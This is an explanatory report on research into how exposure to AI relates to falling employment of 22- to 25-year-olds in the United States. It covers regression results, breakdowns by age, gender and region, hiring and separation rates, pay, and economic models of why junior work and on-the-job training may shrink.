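The kept-pace shortfall comes without a margin of error. To see whether chance differences between occupations could explain the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a second, simpler regression. For each of 608 occupations, they calculated the percentage change in the number of 22- to 25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2026. They then compared the average change in each quintile with the average in quintile 1, giving occupations with more workers more weight:

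change(o) = a + b₂Q₂(o) + b₃Q₃(o) + b₄Q₄(o) + b₅Q₅(o) + error(o)

Here o is an occupation, and Q₅(o) equals 1 if that occupation is in the fifth quintile and 0 otherwise. The other Q terms work the same way. The constant a is the average change in quintile 1, and b₅ is the average change in quintile 5 minus that in quintile 1. This regression has no firm-time effects, so it includes differences between firms, as the kept-pace shortfall does.

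The authors' preferred sample for this regression is the longer panel of firms with records since January 2018. They also report results for the main sample, which starts in January 2021. The figures below are differences from quintile 1 in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Quintile | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.9 (4.0) | +6.4 (4.6) |
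| 3 | −1.3 (4.2) | 0.0 (4.0) |
| 4 | −14.5 (4.1) | −16.4 (3.8) |
| 5 (most exposed) | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |

Employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. The standard error is 3.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 25 points. Chance variation between occupations is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, though its exact size is uncertain.

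The first three exposure quintiles are statistically indistinguishable from one another, and almost the whole drop comes between the third and the fourth. It is therefore reasonable to compare the top two quintiles with the other three, as the kept-pace shortfall does. The authors had already grouped the quintiles this way in August 2025, so they did not choose the dividing line to suit the newer data.

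Trends also varied considerably within quintiles. Over the period, the number of young workers rose in about 30% of the occupations in the most exposed quintile and did not rise in about 40% of those in the least exposed quintile.

The standard error covers only the variation between occupations. It doesn't include errors from how the authors fill in job titles or possible differences between ADP's clients and other employers. It also doesn't account for other differences between exposed and less exposed occupations, and the gap shrinks considerably when the regression controls for education.

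## Which workers fell behind, and were they dismissed or never hired?

The workers who fell behind were 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles. Their number fell by 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people for these jobs rather than dismissed more of those they already had. Total employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6% over the same period, and even the most exposed quintile grew by about 4%. The young workers in the two most exposed quintiles made up about 4% of the sample at the start, so the fall in their number took less than half a percentage point off total growth.

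### Employment by age

Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%. Losses in exposed jobs lowered it by about six percentage points, and gains in other jobs raised it by about four. Employment grew in every older age group, with the largest increase, 11%, among 35- to 40-year-olds.

In the less exposed occupations, young workers did about as well as anyone else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in the three least exposed quintiles grew by 5% to 16% across age groups, with no clear order by age, and by about 10% for 22- to 25-year-olds. Older workers also did well in exposed occupations, where employment of 35- to 49-year-olds grew by about 10%. The decline was therefore concentrated among young workers in exposed occupations, and any explanation has to account for both age and occupation.

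The regression across occupations gives a separate estimate for each age group. These are the differences in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Age | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| 26–30 | −4.8 (3.3) | −7.4 (2.8) |
| 31–34 | −1.4 (3.0) | −3.0 (2.8) |
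| 35–40 | +0.1 (3.1) | −3.2 (2.6) |
| 41–49 | +3.1 (3.2) | +1.7 (2.4) |
| 50 and over | −0.9 (2.9) | −1.7 (2.3) |

The gap is far smaller for workers over 25, but it may not disappear entirely at that age. Among 26- to 30-year-olds, it is statistically significant in the sample that starts in 2021 but not in the longer one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also reports muted signs of a similar pattern up to age 34.

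Some of the gap among 26- to 30-year-olds may come from people who missed out on jobs when they were younger and have since turned 26. A graduate who was 23 in early 2023 and found no office job was 26 by the summer of 2026. If these graduates don't catch up, the gap among 26- to 30-year-olds should widen over the next few years, even if employers start hiring graduates again.

### Software developers and customer service representatives

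Software development is the best-known example of the decline. The first version of the paper reported that by July 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard still shows large declines for this group, along with modest declines among developers in the next-youngest groups and growth among the older ones.

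Customer service representatives show much the same pattern as developers: employment fell noticeably among workers up to age 30 and grew among older ones. The similarity is informative because the two occupations have little in common apart from high AI exposure. Developers usually have degrees, and many work for technology companies, which cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Customer service representatives work in almost every industry and often have no degree.

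Developers are also too small a group to account for the overall result. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles for young workers was 19.0 percentage points, compared with 19.3 when they were included. Leaving out everyone who works at technology firms reduced the gap to 16.6 points.

### Women and men

Young women have lost more ground than young men. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives these average yearly changes in employment since November 2022 for workers aged 22 to 25:

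| | Most exposed quintile | Least exposed quintile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −4.5% | +1.3% | 5.8 points |
| Men | −2.5% | +2.7% | 5.2 points |

The last column shows that employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell behind employment in the least exposed jobs by a similar amount for men and women. Women's employment grew more slowly than men's in every quintile, including the one with cleaners and warehouse labourers, so something besides AI exposure must be slowing it.

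Women are also more likely to work in exposed occupations. About 44% of young women in the sample work in the most exposed quintile, compared with 32% of young men. The lab concludes that this difference, more than different treatment within occupations, explains why the AI-related decline affects women more heavily.

Within the top quintile, the most common jobs also differ between women and men. Among workers of all ages, the five largest occupations for women include customer service representatives, accountants and human resources specialists. The five largest for men include software developers and managers of computer systems.

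Over the most recent year in the lab's breakdown, employment of young women fell by 5.4% in the most exposed quintile and by 3.6% in the least exposed. Employment of young men fell by 3.1% in the most exposed quintile and grew by 1.1% in the least exposed. The difference between the two quintiles was 1.8 points for women and 4.2 for men. This is only one year of data, but it suggests that young women's recent losses have less to do with AI exposure than their losses in previous years did.

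### Regions

The gap appears in all four of the regions that the Census Bureau uses, but its size varies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report these figures for workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026:

| Region | Change in employment, most exposed quintile | Gap to the least exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| West | −21% | 26 points |
| Northeast | −13% | 26 points |
| Midwest | −9% | 14 points |
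| South | −7% | 16 points |

The gap is equally wide in the West and the Northeast, but exposed jobs fell much further in the West. About half of the Northeast's gap exists because the least exposed jobs grew by roughly 13%. The regional estimates have standard errors of four to five points, so a ten-point difference between two regions could be partly due to chance.

The study also sorted states by Claude use relative to the size of the labour force. In the states with the heaviest use, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states with the lightest use. One would expect this pattern if AI were reducing entry-level jobs, but also if technology and finance companies had cut back for other reasons, since the states with the heaviest use probably have a lot of those companies.

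### The latest monthly figures

The Canaries Dashboard tracks a sample of about 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. Each quintile of AI exposure contains the same number of occupations, but the most exposed quintile accounts for 38% of employment and the least exposed for 6%.

In July 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier. It was the 34th month in a row with a year-on-year fall, in a run that began in October 2023, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and its partner ADP Research. Employment of this age group in all occupations was down 1.3%. The year-on-year changes for June and July were:

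| | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 25, high exposure | −4.3% | −3.0% |
| All ages, high exposure | −0.2% | +0.1% |
| All ages, least exposed | +0.6% | +1.1% |

The smaller fall in July is weak evidence of a recovery because it is only one month of data, and the dashboard's sample changes slightly with each update. Firms must have records for a five-year period to be included, and that period moves forward by a month each time. When the lab updated the dashboard on 21 October 2026, it still described the declines among young workers in exposed jobs as deepening.

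The bottom two rows show a broader slowdown that has received less notice. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) put average employment growth since November 2022, for workers of all ages, at 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and 2.0% in the least exposed. By the summer of 2026, growth had almost stopped in the most exposed occupations and had slowed in the least exposed. Employers in this sample have become more reluctant to add staff of any kind.

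### Fewer hires or more departures

A group of 100 customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 might lose 50 members in a year, with 30 resigning or losing their jobs and 20 turning 26. If employers hire 50 new ones, the group stays at 100. If they hire only 45, it shrinks to 95, although no additional workers have lost their jobs. It also shrinks to 95 if they hire 50 but dismiss five additional people. The two cases look the same in a count of workers, although the first harms job seekers and the second harms existing employees.

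Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026. The workers counted at the end of the period are therefore almost entirely different people from those counted at the start, and most of them were under 22 when ChatGPT came out. If employers don't hire enough young people to replace those who turn 26, the group shrinks within a few years even if no one is dismissed.

To separate the two cases, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at which workers appear on each firm's payroll from one month to the next. A worker who is on the payroll this month but was not last month counts as a hire. One who was there last month and is gone this month counts as a separation. The authors add up each kind of event over twelve months and divide by the number of workers at the start:

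hiring rate = hires over twelve months ÷ employment twelve months earlier

separation rate = separations over twelve months ÷ employment twelve months earlier

The researchers calculate both rates for every combination of age group and exposure quintile. In the example above, the hiring rate falls from 50% to 45% in the first case, and the separation rate rises from 30% to 35% in the second. They separately count workers who turn 26 and workers who move to an occupation in another quintile, and find that neither number changed enough to explain the decline.

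Hiring and separation rates both fell after 2022 for every age group and at every level of exposure to AI. Among young workers, the separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed one. If firms had been replacing young staff with AI on a large scale, that rate should have risen. A gap in hiring rates did open after 2022 between more and less exposed young workers. The paper shows the rates in charts but does not state the size of the gap.

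The separation rate counts dismissals, resignations and retirements together, so it can fall even when dismissals rise. Resignations fall when few companies are hiring. If ten fewer people resign and five more are dismissed, separations still fall by five. The payroll results rule out a rise in dismissals large enough to outweigh the fall in resignations, but not a smaller one.

A company that loses fewer employees has fewer vacancies to fill, so some of the drop in hiring would have happened even if no employer had wanted a smaller staff. Fewer departures can't explain the whole drop, because employment in the exposed jobs would then have stayed level, and it fell.

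Some economists attribute young workers' difficulties to a "low hire, low fire" labour market, one with few hires and few dismissals, rather than to AI. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management took this view and asked, "where is the AI jobs crisis?" A general slowdown in hiring hurts anyone who doesn't yet have a job, but it can explain the Stanford result only if it hurts young people in exposed occupations more than those in other occupations.

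The same cut in hiring might reduce the number of young workers more in some jobs than in others, even without AI. Suppose an office and a warehouse each have 100 workers aged 22 to 25 and need 50 new ones a year to stay at that number. The office hires 50 graduates. The warehouse hires 30, and the other 20 are existing staff who joined at 18 or 19 and have now turned 22. If both cut hiring by a fifth, the office ends up ten workers short and the warehouse only six.

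Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss this possibility, which they credit to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis blog post. Their best reply is that a similar gap appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree. In those groups, more and less exposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new hires, so an equal cut in hiring should not create much of a gap. They also argue that firms hired too few young people into exposed jobs to keep the number of young workers in those jobs stable, which is true but mostly restates the decline that needs explaining.

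Researchers have also found fewer young hires in government records and at some firms that adopt AI, so the ADP data isn't the only evidence that the decline comes from reduced hiring.

### Layoffs in California

Unemployment claims can help identify dismissals that a total of all separations could hide. In the United States, people can generally claim unemployment insurance if they lose a job through no fault of their own, but not if they resign. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched each new claim in California to the AI exposure of the person's last job. The state updates a public tracker based on this work every month. The tracker, on the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* page, shows the number and share of claims by level of exposure, broken down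 by age, education, industry and region.

UCLA's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026) says researchers found no statewide surge in layoffs up to May 2026 among workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. They did find early signs of disruption, which The Next Web (2026) reported were in the San Francisco Bay Area and among college-educated workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the result as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees. This seems to conflict with their own finding that separations fell.

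Both results can be right because they cover different people. The Stanford finding is about 22- to 25-year-olds across the country, while the California one is about graduates of all ages in a single state. The strongest regional signs in California were in the centre of the technology industry. A 45-year-old engineer who loses a job in San Francisco adds to the California figures but doesn't affect the Stanford figures for young workers. Even among people of the same age in the same place, layoffs could rise while total separations fell, if resignations fell by more than layoffs rose.

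The tracker does not capture graduates whom nobody hires, because someone who has never had a job normally has no earnings on which to base a claim. It could therefore miss most of the decline that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe, so the absence of a statewide surge in claims is not evidence against that decline.

To check that the tracker would pick up layoffs, the California researchers looked at six big companies that, between March 2024 and April 2025, had publicly described mass layoffs as "AI-driven". They took the planned layoff dates from the notices that employers must file in advance. Unemployment claims rose after those dates, and about 58% of the affected workers filed one within ten weeks, after an adjustment for normal turnover, according to TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker finds no statewide layoff surge*.

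The check shows that the tracker can detect a large layoff, though it misses many of the people involved. It can't show that AI was the reason, because employers supplied the label "AI-driven" and may prefer it to admitting that business is bad. The researchers concluded that there have not yet been enough such layoffs to show up in the statewide figures.

### Pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found hardly any difference in the growth of inflation-adjusted base pay between age groups or between exposure quintiles, although one would expect employers who want fewer young workers to offer them less pay as well as fewer jobs.

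A fall in hiring could hide a fall in pay, because average pay rises when beginners make up a smaller share of staff. Suppose a company has ten young analysts, five new ones on $50,000 and five with two years' experience on $60,000. Their average pay is $55,000. If the company next hires only two beginners while keeping five experienced analysts, the average rises to about $57,100, although nobody is paid more for the same job.

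The authors dealt with this by looking separately at two groups:

- **Job-stayers**, who remained at the same firm throughout. Their real base pay grew more slowly in more exposed occupations, but this was true of older workers as well as young ones.
- **New hires.** For young people, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. For older people, it rose modestly faster in exposed jobs.

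In both groups the differences were small compared with the employment gap of about 20 percentage points. The slower growth for job-stayers also fits poorly with the decline in employment, which is concentrated among the young.

Software developers are a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference had narrowed by 2026. The study suggests that companies may have cut back mainly on their lower-paid junior engineers, which would raise the average, as in the example. It also mentions a possible shortage of applicants, which would push up pay and reduce hiring. The study found no such pattern for the most exposed quintile as a whole.

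Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. If a software company gave its new engineers fewer shares, or a sales team earned less commission, the ADP figures would not show it. The results therefore can't rule out a fall in young workers' total earnings.

One explanation for the steady base pay is that wages are sticky, meaning employers are slow to change them and especially slow to cut them. A pay cut angers existing staff, and a lower starting salary can be awkward when last year's recruits earn more for the same work, so it is easier to advertise fewer jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite recent research that finds wages are sticky even for new hires.

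Wage stickiness becomes a less convincing explanation the longer the decline lasts. Employers can reduce a salary's real value without cutting it, by leaving it unchanged while prices rise, and they had more than three and a half years to do so.

The authors also suggest that AI pushes pay in both directions. They draw on an argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that a technology's effect on pay depends on which of a job's tasks it takes over. If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so the job may employ fewer people at higher pay. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and pay tends to fall. A mixture of the two effects could leave average pay almost unchanged while the number of jobs falls.

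## Why might AI affect junior workers first?

Each occupation has a single AI exposure score, so a 24-year-old accountant and a 50-year-old accountant have the same score. Exposure alone therefore can't explain why employment in exposed jobs fell among young workers and grew among many older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that differences in what the age groups know may explain the gap.

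The Stanford researchers distinguish between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge has been written down, so people can learn it from textbooks, courses or procedures. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, mentoring and repeated experience, and even people who have it often struggle to explain it. For example, a new accounting graduate and a colleague with 20 years of practice both know the rules for recording a lease, but the colleague may also sense when a client's figures look too tidy.

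Language models learn mainly from text, so they should be good at codified knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. The study suggests that AI may be taking over the easily checked, procedural tasks that used to justify hiring beginners. Experienced staff can use the same tools to get more done, because they know what to ask for and can often tell when the answer is wrong. The study offers this as one possible mechanism and tests it by looking at the kind of knowledge an occupation requires and at how people use AI for its tasks.

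### Scoring occupations for codified and tacit knowledge

In an appendix, Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that they asked GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI language model, to read the descriptions of ADP's 7,514 job titles and score each job from 1 to 10 for its reliance on codified knowledge and, in a separate request, for its reliance on tacit knowledge. Their instructions taught the model the distinction with examples from O\*NET:

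| | Codified | Tacit |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Mathematics, law, accounting, medicine | Management, machinery, building, counselling |
| Activities | Processing information, analysing data, checking compliance | Coaching, resolving conflicts, thinking creatively |
| Skills | Programming, quality control | Negotiation, judgement, complex problem solving |

An occupation's score for each kind of knowledge is the average of the scores of all its job titles. The occupation counts as high in that kind if its score is above the average for the workforce in November 2022, and low otherwise. An occupation can be high in both kinds.

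The main text of the paper describes a different method, which uses the formal education an occupation requires as a proxy for codified knowledge, and work experience and on-the-job training as a proxy for tacit knowledge. It also adds some O\*NET data to each measure. The published chart uses the groups from the appendix, so it appears to show the language model's scores.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Among mid-career and senior workers, it grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Both results fit the hypothesis, but only the result for older workers remains statistically significant after controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

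This leaves the explanation weakest for young workers, who matter most here because their employment is what fell. The instructions to the language model defined codified knowledge as the kind that education can teach, so graduate occupations were bound to score high. Controlling for education may therefore remove part of the effect being studied, or it may reveal that something else was hurting graduates.

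The scores also describe whole occupations, but the hypothesis is about differences between beginners and experienced workers in the same occupation. A trainee accountant gets the same score as a partner for each kind of knowledge. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need to know which tasks each worker does, and payroll records don't show that.

### Employment by type of AI use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard data on how people use AI as their most direct evidence on the mechanism. They included automating use, complementary use and overall use of Claude in one regression, which in effect compares occupations that differ in one measure but are similar in the other two.

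The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more of each type of use. A standard deviation measures how far occupations typically lie from the average. Asterisks mark statistically significant estimates at the 5% level. The "later" columns use conversation data from September 2025 to April 2026 instead of March 2025 data.

| Age | Automating, March 2025 | Automating, later | Complementary, March 2025 | Complementary, later |
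|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8\* | −8.4\* | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6\* | −4.1\* | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8\* | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4\* | +2.4\* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4\* |

For 22- to 25-year-olds, one standard deviation more automating AI use is associated with employment growth about ten percentage points lower. The difference shrinks with age and is below one point for people over 40. Complementary use is associated with slightly higher growth for those older workers but shows no clear benefit for young ones. The overall amount of AI use has no statistically significant relationship with young workers' employment once the regression accounts for the type of use.

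The age pattern is what one would expect if AI replaced beginners' work and supported experienced workers, but it is still a correlation. Nobody randomly chose which occupations would use AI to automate work, and the tasks people hand over entirely to Claude may be ones that companies were already cutting back on or sending abroad.

The decline in junior employment could also have led to more automating use of Claude, rather than the reverse. Unlike the exposure scores, the data on Claude use date from 2025 and 2026, when the decline was well under way. A department that had stopped replacing its juniors for budget reasons might have started giving their work to Claude.

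### Expert and inexpert tasks

The distinction between a job's simple and expert tasks, which may help explain the steady base pay, also matters for who gets hired. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared two occupations that both lost many routine tasks to computers between 1980 and 2018:

| | Employment, 1980 → 2018 | Average real hourly pay, 1980 → 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million → 1.11 million | $13.07 → $18.17 |
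| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million → 1.48 million | $14.30 → $12.43 |

Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving, which fewer people were qualified to do. More people could do the work of inventory clerks after it lost its harder tasks, such as working out prices, and was reduced to counting and stocking.

In their model, Autor and Thompson assume that workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise, but none above it. They also assume that each worker in an occupation has to do all the tasks that people still perform there, so an employer can't give the hard ones to someone else. In data on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson found that pay and employment did tend to move in opposite directions when the expertise a job required changed.

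The same task can be easy in one job and difficult in another. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), an essay for general readers, gives the example of basic coding, which is routine for a senior software engineer but specialized work for a junior developer. If AI writes basic code, it takes over the easiest part of the senior engineer's job but the hardest part of the junior developer's.

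The effect on beginners depends on whether junior and senior roles count as one occupation. If junior developer is a separate occupation, the job should become easier to get and pay less, as happened to inventory clerks. If juniors and seniors belong to the same occupation, entry requirements should rise, leaving fewer beginners on higher pay. The fall in young workers' employment in the ADP records fits the second case, but their base pay did not rise with exposure to AI, although it should have in that case.

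*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites some evidence of the predicted rise in pay, from a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries. They found that after ChatGPT launched, wages were slightly higher in jobs where the tasks exposed to AI were the less skilled ones.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because computers made each clerk so productive that companies needed fewer of them, whatever the entry requirements. Their model rules this out by assuming that when the price of an occupation's work falls, demand for it grows by a larger percentage. The effect of AI on juniors depends heavily on whether that assumption holds for work done with AI.

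### A junior or a senior with AI

Suppose a senior consultant runs a small firm with one junior and sells market reports for $1,000 each. A report takes eight hours of research and drafting and eight hours of analysis that only the consultant can do. Each works 160 hours a month, so together they produce 20 reports a month. The consultant would produce ten alone. The junior costs $5,000 a month and brings in an extra $10,000, so employing the junior is profitable.

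Now the consultant buys an AI tool for $1,000 a month per user. With it, the consultant can finish a report in eight hours, including time spent checking the AI's work. If a junior with the same tool prepares each report first, the consultant needs five hours per report, and the two can produce 32 reports a month.

| Arrangement | Reports sold per month | Income after paying for the junior and AI |
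|---|---|---|
| Consultant and junior, no AI | 20 | $15,000 |
| Consultant with AI | 20 | $19,000 |
| Consultant and junior with AI | 20 | $13,000 |
| Consultant and junior with AI | 32 | $25,000 |

If customers still want only 20 reports a month, the consultant earns most by working with AI and not replacing the junior when they leave. AI has made the junior more productive too, but there is no demand for the extra reports they could produce.

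A junior with AI costs $6,000 a month, the price of six reports. Hiring one again pays once the firm can sell more than 26 reports a month, or 30% more than before. If the consultant has to cut the price to $900 to find those customers, the firm must sell at least 29.

Growth in demand can therefore reverse the result, but only if it is large enough to use the time that AI saves. If demand rose only to 23 or 24 reports, the consultant would turn some work away, but not enough to make hiring a junior worthwhile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in a footnote that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how strongly demand responds.

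### Who pays for the training

The consultant's calculation leaves out that the junior is learning to become a senior. A firm has limited reason to care about this, because a trained employee can leave for a competitor. The economist Gary Becker concluded that companies therefore won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes how law firms cover the cost of training by billing clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews. Firms could lose that income if AI can review the contracts.

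*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain. Beginners can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they work for the firm in exchange. AI makes the simplest work nearly worthless. As Rayo told Kellogg Insight in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI can also make a fully trained person more productive, which gives beginners more to learn and makes advanced trainees more valuable to the firm.

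Which effect is larger depends on a ratio. The top figure is what a fully trained person produces, and the bottom figure is what a beginner produces who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the ratio is above e, the mathematical constant of about 2.718, the model guarantees that training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. Here is an invented law firm at three points in time:

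| | Fully trained lawyer | Beginner just better than AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | $300,000 | $100,000 | 3.0 |
| AI improves at routine work | $300,000 | $150,000 | 2.0 |
| AI also helps the trained lawyer more | $450,000 | $150,000 | 3.0 |

In the middle row, the firm has less knowledge worth teaching, so training is shorter and the firm gets less work out of each trainee. It may still hire some, because a ratio below e removes the guarantee but does not always make training unprofitable. Further advances in AI could then end the arrangement altogether. To find out which row applies to it, a firm would have to measure what its experts produce with AI and what AI produces without them.

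Rayo mentions several ways to keep apprenticeships going. Trainees could accept lower pay for longer after they qualify, or governments could offer grants and loans. He would prefer universities to teach broad principles well enough for graduates to start above the level of AI.

AI can also make junior jobs less valuable as training without reducing their number. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which beginners acquire tacit knowledge from the expert they work beside. If there are 12 graduates and each expert needs four assistants, the three best experts train everyone. If AI reduces the need to three assistants per expert, a fourth, less able expert can find staff and start work. All 12 graduates still have jobs and the profession produces more, but progress slows because three of them now learn from a weaker teacher and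 later pass on what they learned.

Ide's model also allows for the opposite outcome. If AI saves the best experts enough time to run two projects each, the top two take on six assistants each and train all 12 graduates. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the less favourable case better, though there is little direct evidence on who now trains whom.

The assumption that people learn by working near experts has better support. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues, who found that younger engineers at a large company who shared an office with experienced coworkers received more feedback and later wrote better code.

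The number of entry-level jobs stays the same in Ide's basic model, so the model can't explain the shortfall in the ADP records. It does suggest that job counts could understate the harm, because a graduate who finds work at a weaker firm still counts as employed.

Employers might respond by giving beginners different work to practise on. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a career path for call centres in which junior staff start by handling calls, move on to difficult cases, and then evaluate and design automated conversations. They would develop judgement by correcting AI's work. It is unclear whether companies will pay for such a path or just hire fewer juniors.

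### The call-centre study

The strongest objection to the idea that AI replaces beginners comes from a study Brynjolfsson co-wrote. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large American software company, most of them in the Philippines. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats with customers. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

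With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no gain. Agents with less than a month in the job improved the most, and those with more than a year did not improve. After two months, new agents with AI performed as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months. The quality of the best agents' conversations fell slightly.

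The company didn't choose at random who got the assistant first, so the researchers compared changes in performance among agents who had it with changes among colleagues who did not yet have it. In a pilot with about 50 workers, the company did assign access at random, and the results were similar.

A larger randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba supports the main finding. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI assistant helped the weaker customer service agents most. With the assistant, the top fifth of agents received lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem.

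Even if AI helps beginners most, companies may need fewer of them. The call-centre study measured how much each agent got done, but had no data on how many agents the company wanted or what it paid them. In an invented example, a call centre handles 230 chats an hour with 50 experienced agents, who resolve 2.6 each, and 50 novices, who resolve 2.0 each. AI raises the novices' rate by 30%, to 2.6, so the same 230 chats now require 89 agents instead of 100. If the company keeps all 50 experienced agents, it needs only 39 novices.

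AI can reduce entry-level employment without layoffs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond cite industry estimates that 60% of call-centre agents leave each year, so a company can shrink its staff within months by not filling vacancies. They also found that fewer agents quit once they had an AI assistant, mainly among newer staff. That benefits current staff but leaves fewer openings for new applicants.

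A company could instead hire more novices and fewer experienced people, which could save money if novices with AI work as fast as experienced agents. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond say that firms might hire more novices or try to build AI that replaces them altogether. Their results can't show which is more likely. In the ADP records, employment of young customer service representatives fell while that of older ones grew, so American employers don't seem to have replaced experienced staff with novices on a large scale.

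The effect also depends on the kind of AI. The assistant in the call-centre study complemented agents by suggesting replies while they handled chats. When a chatbot resolves the problem itself, the chat never reaches an agent. Alibaba uses both kinds. Its customers first talk to a chatbot, and only the cases it can't resolve go to a person. An experiment among the remaining agents can show that AI makes them faster, but not how many agents the company would need without the chatbot.

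### Can AI learn tacit knowledge?

The call-centre study raises a further problem for the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge. The company that built the assistant trained it on past chats and marked those of the best agents. Their skill lay partly in things no manual covered, such as knowing when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer. The assistant passed some of this tacit knowledge on to beginners, but according to the Stanford hypothesis, such knowledge should remain an advantage of experienced workers.

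Some of the agents also seem to have learned from the software. When it failed and made no suggestions, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it. AI might therefore replace part of the training that beginners lose when it takes over their routine work, provided that employers still hire them.

Autor and Thompson think the main difference between modern AI and earlier software is that AI can learn from examples instead of only following rules people have written down. If they are right, experience protects workers only until AI has enough examples of what experienced people do.

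AI has also improved a lot since the decline among young workers began. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the answers are easy to check, so the results are a better guide to technical work than to managing a client or a team. Still, a project that takes a professional more than three working days is beyond the routine work of a beginner.

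The idea that AI mainly replaces what graduates learn from books therefore fits the models of 2023 better than those of late 2026. If AI is now taking over experienced people's work, the employment gap should start to appear at higher ages. In the data up to June 2026, the gap was much smaller among 26- to 30-year-olds than among younger workers and absent among those in their forties. A gap among people in their forties would be especially informative because, until the late 2030s, it couldn't come from people who missed out on a first job after ChatGPT's release, who will still be younger than that.

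## Did the gap begin before ChatGPT or come from rising interest rates?

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations was already falling behind by that summer, ChatGPT and its successors can't fully explain the gap. Economists call a gap that starts before its supposed cause a pre-trend. Pre-trends are a particular problem for the Stanford study because it measures every change from November 2022.

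A gap that began before ChatGPT doesn't rule out AI either. AI could have prolonged a decline that something else started, so how much the gap has changed matters as well as when it began.

### The pandemic boom and its reversal

Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced the gap back to January 2018 with their longer panel of firms. The table shows roughly how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile moved relative to the least exposed one:

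| Date | Difference from the 2018–2019 level |
|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | +13 points |
| November 2022 | about 0 |
| June 2026 | −17 points |

The exposed group fell about 30 points from its peak. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took the group below its old baseline.

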